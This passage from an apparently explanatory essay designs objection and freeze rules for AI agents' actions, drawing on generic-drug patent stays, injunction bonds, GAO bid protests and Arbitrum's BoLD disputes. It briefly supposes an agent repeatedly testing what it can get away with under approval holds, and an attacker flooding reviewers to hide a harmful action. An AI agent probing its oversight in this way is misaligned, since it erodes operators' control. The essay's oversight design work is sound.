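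The gate should notify the objector as soon as someone uses the override. Within a few days, a reviewer who neither used the override nor set the agent's task should hear from both sides and establish what the person who used it knew at the time. The warning about the biscuits, for example, would still have been reasonable if the batch number had turned out to be wrong. If the override was unjustified, the operator should pay for the harm and consider taking the override power away from whoever used it.

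The reviewer should also count the overrides. An override once a year is probably a response to an emergency, but weekly overrides suggest that the ordinary deadline is too long or that nobody is on duty to decide.

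## Preventing abuse of the power to freeze

Objectors can misuse a freeze, just as operators can misuse an override. If an objection automatically freezes the action, someone who profits from the delay can gain by objecting even if the objection is later rejected.

Suppose a company's agent is about to cancel an old server, from which the supplier makes $400 a day. If the supplier objects and the freeze lasts ten days, it makes another $4,000. Writing the objection takes $50 of an employee's time. The company charges $1,000 for a baseless objection, but manages to show that one was baseless only 60% of the time. The supplier can still expect to gain $4,000 − $50 − $600, or $3,350. A baseless objection pays whenever:

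G × T > K + q × B

Here G is the objector's gain per day, T is the length of the freeze, K is the cost of objecting, B is the penalty and q is the chance of having to pay it. The penalty would have to be about $6,600 to make this objection unprofitable. If somebody could dismiss the objection within a day, a penalty of about $600 would be enough.

### The 30-month stay on generic drugs

The best-documented case of this kind of abuse is in American drug law. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it easier to sell generic copies of brand-name drugs, but it also gave brand-name companies an automatic freeze:

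1. The brand-name company lists the patents on its drug in the Orange Book, a register that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes.
2. A generic company applies to sell a copy before those patents expire. It has to notify the patent holder and explain why the patents are invalid or why its copy does not infringe them.
3. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot approve the copy for 30 months, unless the patents expire or the generic company wins in court sooner.

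No judge looks at the merits before the stay begins, and the brand-name company does not have to deposit any money. The FDA does not check whether a patent belongs in the Orange Book either, because it believes it lacks the resources and expertise.

In July 2002, the FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* examined 104 drugs whose patents generic companies had challenged. The brand-name company sued the first challenger over 75 of them. By June 2002, the generic companies had won 22 of the 30 cases that courts had decided. But a single stay of FDA approval probably caused little extra delay, because the FDA took an average of 25.5 months to approve a generic even when nobody sued, and a trial court took about as long to decide a patent case.

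Stacking one stay on another caused the worse delays. If a brand-name company listed another patent after the generic company had applied, the generic company had to respond to that patent too, and a lawsuit over it started another 30-month stay. The FTC found that this had happened with eight drugs, six of them since 1998. The additional stays delayed approval by 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the later patents in four of the eight cases, and the brand-name company had lost all four.

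One of the drugs was Tiazac, which treats high blood pressure. Its maker, Biovail, had sued the generic company Andrx and lost, so the stay was due to end by February 2001. In *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris*, Muris (2003), who chaired the FTC, described the agency's accusation that Biovail acquired the rights to a new patent from another company just before the stay ended. The FTC alleged that Biovail then listed the patent as covering Tiazac, which opened the way to a second stay.

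The FTC recommended allowing only one automatic stay for each generic application. The FDA adopted a similar limit in June 2003, and Congress put one into law that December. A patent listed after the generic company has applied no longer triggers a stay. The patent holder can still sue over it, but has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction. Congress also let a generic company that is sued ask the court to remove an improper listing.

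A company can still get its one stay from a patent that should not be on the list. The FTC challenged more than 100 listings in November 2023 and more than 300 others in April 2024. Many were for devices such as inhalers and injector pens. The FDA passes such challenges to the company and leaves the listing in place if the company insists it is correct. Amneal, which wanted to sell a generic version of Teva's ProAir HFA inhaler, went to court instead. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld an order that Teva remove five patents from the list, because they covered parts of the inhaler and did not claim its active ingredient.

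### Security for the other side's losses

When a US federal judge grants an interim injunction, Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the party that asked for it to provide security, usually a bond. The judge sets the amount they consider proper to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. The federal government is exempt.

The judge has to set the amount of the bond before anyone knows what the losses will be. The valve maker Coyne-Delany obtained an injunction that delayed new toilet valves for an Illinois prison. The state asked for a $50,000 bond, but the judge expected the company to win and set it at $5,000. The company lost on appeal, and the state put its losses at about $56,000. In 1983 Judge Posner, who later wrote the threshold formula, held that a defendant in this position should normally recover its losses even if the other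 side sued in good faith. He limited that recovery to the amount of the bond.

The judge's confidence in Coyne-Delany's case led to a small bond, which was the wrong response to the risk that he was mistaken. An agent's operator should base the security on what a wrong freeze would cost. In the database example, that was $8,000, whether the colleague seemed likely to be right or not. (Whether a colleague should have to put up $8,000 is another matter.)

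The 30-month stay requires no bond, so a generic company that wins its patent case normally receives no compensation for the months it waited. This may be tolerable for a single stay that overlaps with the FDA's own review, but a second stay can keep a finished product off the market.

### Liability for a wrongful freeze

A company that has lost money to an abusive freeze can sometimes sue afterwards. But American antitrust law generally protects companies that petition the government, even when they hope to hurt a competitor. Bristol-Myers Squibb relied on this protection when opponents accused it of using fraudulent filings to list a patent on its anxiety drug BuSpar. A judge rejected the defence in February 2002. Muris pointed out that the ruling did not make every improper listing illegal, because the opponents still had to prove an antitrust violation.

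The FTC brought its own case, which also covered two of the company's cancer drugs. The three drugs had annual sales of nearly $2 billion, and the FTC alleged that patients and other buyers had overpaid by hundreds of millions of dollars. Bristol-Myers agreed to pay about $670 million to settle lawsuits by states and private parties. The settlement was a serious penalty, but it came years after some patients had gone without cheaper drugs.

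The FTC's settlements also took away some of the companies' power to object. They barred Biovail from triggering another stay on generic Tiazac, and Bristol-Myers from triggering a stay with any patent it lists after a generic company has applied. An operator could apply the same remedy much faster by making an objector who has knowingly lied ask the decision-maker for a freeze instead of getting one automatically.

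Liability should be limited to objectors who knew their claim was false or did not care whether it was true. If a colleague could owe the company $8,000 for being wrong about missing customer records, she might reasonably decide to say nothing. The company would then avoid a few unnecessary freezes but occasionally lose $500,000 because no one objected.

### Making unsuccessful bid protesters pay

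A company that loses the competition to keep its US government contract can often continue the work, and be paid for it, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers its protest. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports a feeling in the market, "whether true or not", that some companies protest for this reason. In section 885 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress asked GAO to propose a way to make unsuccessful protesters pay the government's costs and the winner's lost profits.

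GAO (2025) described how this could work but advised against it. Protests were already rare, affecting about 1.6% of the Defense Department's procurements over five years, though the share was 7.4% for contracts worth more than $1 billion. The department did not track what protests cost it. The winner's profit was often delayed rather than lost, because the agency could move the contract's dates. Small businesses file more than 60% of protests, and GAO feared that penalties would discourage them from protesting or even from bidding, which could raise prices. Arguments about who owed what would also take up time needed to decide protests within 100 days.

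Another concern was GAO's independence. If protesters had to reimburse GAO when it dismissed their protests, people might suspect GAO of dismissing protests for the money. An agent's operator has the same problem if it both decides objections and keeps the forfeited deposits, so the deposits should go to someone else.

Congress went ahead with a narrower rule. According to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*, the House had first proposed making a company that already held the contract hand over its profits if GAO dismissed its protest. Section 875 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, instead directs the Defense Department to let contracting officers withhold up to 5% of what they owe such a company for work during the protest. The company forfeits the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis, according to Bartolanzo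 and Dolman in *The 5 Percent Squeeze*. They argue that the rule could still disproportionately discourage legitimate protests.

The rule may also be too weak to stop the abuse it targets. GAO's reply to Congress cites typical profit margins of about 7% to 13% on government contracts. Suppose a company earns 10% on a contract that pays $2 million a month, and GAO dismisses its baseless protest after 23 days. The government pays the company about $1.5 million for that period, of which about $153,000 is profit. Forfeiting 5% of the payment costs the company about $77,000, or half that profit. It keeps the rest, minus its lawyers' fees, which may well deter it more than the penalty does.

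### Dismissing weak objections early

GAO also limits abuse by closing many protests quickly. In the ten fiscal years to 2024, it closed 10,945 protests without full development, in an average of 23 days. The 5,797 fully developed protests took an average of 78 days. Some of the faster cases presumably closed because the agency gave in, not because the protest was baseless. But GAO usually dismisses a legally insufficient protest within 30 days, before the agency has to produce its records. It has also clarified that allegations must be credible and supported by evidence. According to National Law Review, this standard applies to all protests, not just those about defence contracts.

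A first check of an objection to an agent's pending action could take minutes. Software can dismiss an objection if the action does not exist or the account has no right to object. A person can dismiss one that repeats a question the decision-maker has already answered. In the server example, the supplier would make at most a day's profit from such an objection, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to discourage it.

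The person doing the check should still apply the threshold formula, and not dismiss an objection merely because it is probably wrong.

### One freeze per objector

The 2003 drug law suggests a simple limit on repeated objections. A person's first objection to an action freezes it automatically, and any later objections by the same person go to the decision-maker without extending the freeze. If the colleague who asked about missing customer records finds another problem the next day, she can still report it, and the decision-maker can continue the freeze if the problem is serious. But the colleague cannot keep the database running indefinitely by raising one concern at a time.

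The limit on objections has to apply to a person or company rather than to an account, or a supplier could object through each of its employees. The limit also has to reset if the action changes in an important way. Otherwise, an operator could get a colleague to use up her objection on a harmless deletion and then add the production database to what will be deleted.

This rule does not stop several people from prolonging the freeze by objecting one after another. Preventing that requires a limit on the total delay, which BoLD, described below, was designed to provide for blockchains.

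### Keeping a record of objectors

An objector's record can also affect how much power their next objection has. In August 2016 GAO suspended a small company called Latvian Connection from filing protests for a year. The company had filed 150 protests that fiscal year, many of them about contracts it had little prospect of performing, a pattern that would not have been obvious from any single protest.

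The record should count baseless objections, not all unsuccessful ones. An objector who is right 30% of the time is useful when the possible harm is large, but has about a 17% chance of losing five objections in a row. A rule that suspended people after five straight losses would soon silence many useful objectors. Reputation is also little help with an outsider who objects once in a lifetime, such as a patient whose records an agent is about to disclose.

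### Deposits and challenge periods on blockchains

Some blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain, require a deposit from anyone who wants to object. Arbitrum One processes transactions outside the larger Ethereum blockchain. About once an hour, a participant posts a claim about the results to Ethereum, which does not check the claim but gives others about seven days to dispute it. Users moving money from Arbitrum One back to Ethereum have to wait until this period ends.

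A dispute delays everybody's withdrawals, so Arbitrum based the size of the deposit on the cost of that delay. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion that they might want to withdraw. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum recommends a deposit of 3,600 ether, worth about $9.2 million at the time, for posting an assertion, including a rival one. Fighting the dispute requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. Only participants who support the correct result get their deposits back.

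To find out who is right, the two sides narrow their disagreement. If they disagree about a calculation with a million steps, they compare their results halfway through. If those match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They repeat this about 20 times until a single step is left, which Ethereum can check.

Arbitrum's original system let each participant take part in only one dispute at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson et al., 2024) explains how a group could have exploited this. One member would back a false assertion while the others pretended to back the true one. The others would then challenge that member one by one, each losing as slowly as possible, before any honest participant got a chance. The delay would be about two challenge periods per attacker, or about 20 weeks for ten attackers if each period lasted a week. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a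 list of well-known parties to take part.

BoLD, which replaced this system, limits the delay in two ways. First, participants commit to the whole history of the calculation, so disputes are between versions of that history rather than between people. Anyone can defend the correct version, and if one defender drops out, another can continue. Second, disputes about different false versions run at the same time. The whole process ends within two challenge periods, or about 14 days, regardless of the number of attackers.

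This guarantee holds only if at least one honest participant has enough money to keep responding and attackers cannot block that participant's messages for more than about a week in total. More attackers make the defence more expensive. Arbitrum set its deposits so that attackers would have to spend about $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend.

Other designs require smaller deposits but allow longer delays. In a knockout tournament between rival assertions, the delay grows with the number of rounds. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false assertions could make such a tournament last at least five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. *Dave* (2024) also keeps deposits low, and its delay grows slowly with the number of attackers.

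Large deposits suit blockchains because Ethereum can establish for certain who was wrong. Nobody can do that with most objections to an agent's action, and an honest colleague may be mistaken about a missing record. But an operator can copy the limit on total delay by making all objections to an action share one time limit. If six people object to a deletion one after another and each gets two days, the freeze lasts 12 days, but it lasts only two if later objections join the existing freeze. Allowing a single two-day extension would limit the total to four days, however many people object.

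### Charging the agent for a failed hold

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a charge for AI agents specifically. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, each agent has a budget of "energy", which limits how much it can do. PunkGo automatically holds some actions for a person's approval and reserves all the energy the action needs while it waits. If the person approves, the agent uses the energy as usual. If the person rejects the action or does not answer in time, the agent loses 20% of the reserved energy and gets the rest back.

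In one test, the software reserved 15 units of an agent's 1,000-unit budget for an action. When a person rejected the action, the software charged the agent 20% of the reserved amount, or 3 units, leaving 997. Zhang gives two reasons for the charge: the software has already done some work by the time an action is rejected, and without a charge an agent could keep testing what it can get away with. The rate is adjustable, and Zhang has not yet worked out what rate would best deter such an agent.

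Charging the agent makes sense in that system because the agent's own request triggers the hold. It makes less sense when an outsider's objection triggers a freeze, because the objector could use up the agent's budget without losing anything. With the same figures, 66 pending objections would tie up 990 of the agent's 1,000 units, even if all of them were baseless.

The charge for an expired hold is hard to justify even in PunkGo. A hold can expire because the reviewer was away, which is not the agent's fault. Energy is also just an accounting unit, so the charge affects the operator only if it stops the agent from finishing useful work.

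For objections, it would be fairer to let the outcome determine who pays:

| Outcome | Who should pay for the review |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker upholds the objection | The operator, because its agent proposed a bad action |
| The objection was reasonable but wrong | The operator, as part of the cost of running the agent safely |
| The objection was baseless | The objector |
| Nobody decided in time | The operator, because it is responsible for having somebody available |

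A charge to the operator should come out of the budget of the team that runs the agent. The team then has a reason to fix an agent that keeps attracting justified objections.

### When there are too many objections to read

Even honest objections can overwhelm the people who rule on them. Suppose objections freeze 200 actions a day by a large company's agents, and each freeze takes six minutes to review, for a total of 20 hours. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the company needs four reviewers. If only 5% of the objections are right, the company spends two hours of review time for each correct objection.

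With one reviewer, the company could decide only 60 freezes a day, leaving another 140 undecided. Most freezes would then reach their deadline without a review, and the expiry rule would apply equally to good and bad actions.

The company can do a lot about this without hiring anyone. Suppose 120 of the 200 objections concern the same ten actions. The reviewer can group those objections by action and spend ten minutes on each action, for a total of 100 minutes. The reviewer then checks each of the other 80 objections for one minute, which takes 80 minutes, and dismisses 50 of them. Fully reviewing the last 30 takes three hours. One person can manage the total of six hours.

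The reviewer should start with the actions that could do the most harm or that have the closest deadlines, not with the oldest objections. Otherwise, a dispute about temporary files could delay a decision about patient records.

Someone might also flood reviewers to hide a harmful action among routine ones or to make careful review impossible. In a simulation, Turan found that a system can withstand a larger flood if it sends reviewers fewer routine actions. That result depends on the same assumptions about fatigue as Turan's model of the tired reviewer. The operator can also limit how many freezes one source may trigger in a day and keep the most dangerous actions in a separate queue with its own reviewer.

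### People who cannot afford a deposit

Deposits screen objectors by wealth as well as by honesty, which is a serious drawback. The supplier that gains $4,000 from a freeze will readily risk a $1,000 deposit, but a customer with $300 in the bank cannot post one, even if an agent is about to close her account by mistake.

A deposit can also deter people who can afford it from objecting. Suppose a customer would lose $2,000 if the agent wrongly closed her account, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is about to do so. A delay costs the company $200, so the threshold formula justifies a freeze if the chance is above about 9%. But if she forfeits a $1,000 deposit whenever she is wrong, objecting costs her $700 on average and saves her only $600, so it makes sense for her not to object. If she forfeits the deposit only for a baseless objection, and there is a 5% chance that the decision-maker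 wrongly calls hers baseless, the expected cost falls to $50 and she will object.

Small fees deter fewer honest objectors, but also fewer dishonest ones. GAO introduced a $350 filing fee in 2018 and has since raised it to $500. Protests fell by 31% between fiscal 2018 and 2024, and GAO thinks the fee may have contributed. But the Defense Department also started giving losing bidders better explanations, and Congress had made some smaller orders harder to protest, so nobody can tell how much the fee mattered. A $500 fee probably wouldn't deter a company that could make $153,000 from a few more weeks of work.

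Arbitrum lets people pool their money so that no single defender needs $9 million. This works for users who all stand to lose from the same false assertion. It would not help the customer, who is probably the only person affected by the closure of her account and may have only a day to respond.

American judges sometimes reduce the security required under Rule 65(c) to almost nothing. In 1971, a judge set a $100 bond for environmental groups that had stopped the government from selling offshore oil and gas leases. The government could have recovered little from that bond if the injunction had been wrong, but the groups probably could not have objected if they had needed to cover the government's losses.

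The operator should therefore ask for a deposit only from companies that make money from a delay, and should set it according to how much they could make. For everyone else, it can rely on limits that don't depend on wealth:

| Objector | Deposit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| The user or a colleague | None | One automatic freeze per action, and a record of baseless objections |
| A company that earns money from the delay | More than it could gain, with an allowance for the chance of escaping the penalty | Early dismissal, and liability for false claims |
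| An affected individual | None | One short freeze, with an early check |
| Another agent | None of its own | Its objection counts as its owner's, under the rules for that owner |

A dishonest company could get around the deposit by persuading an individual to object on its behalf. But if somebody checks the objection within a day, the supplier in the server example would make only $400 from this, and would have to find a new person for every server it wanted to keep.
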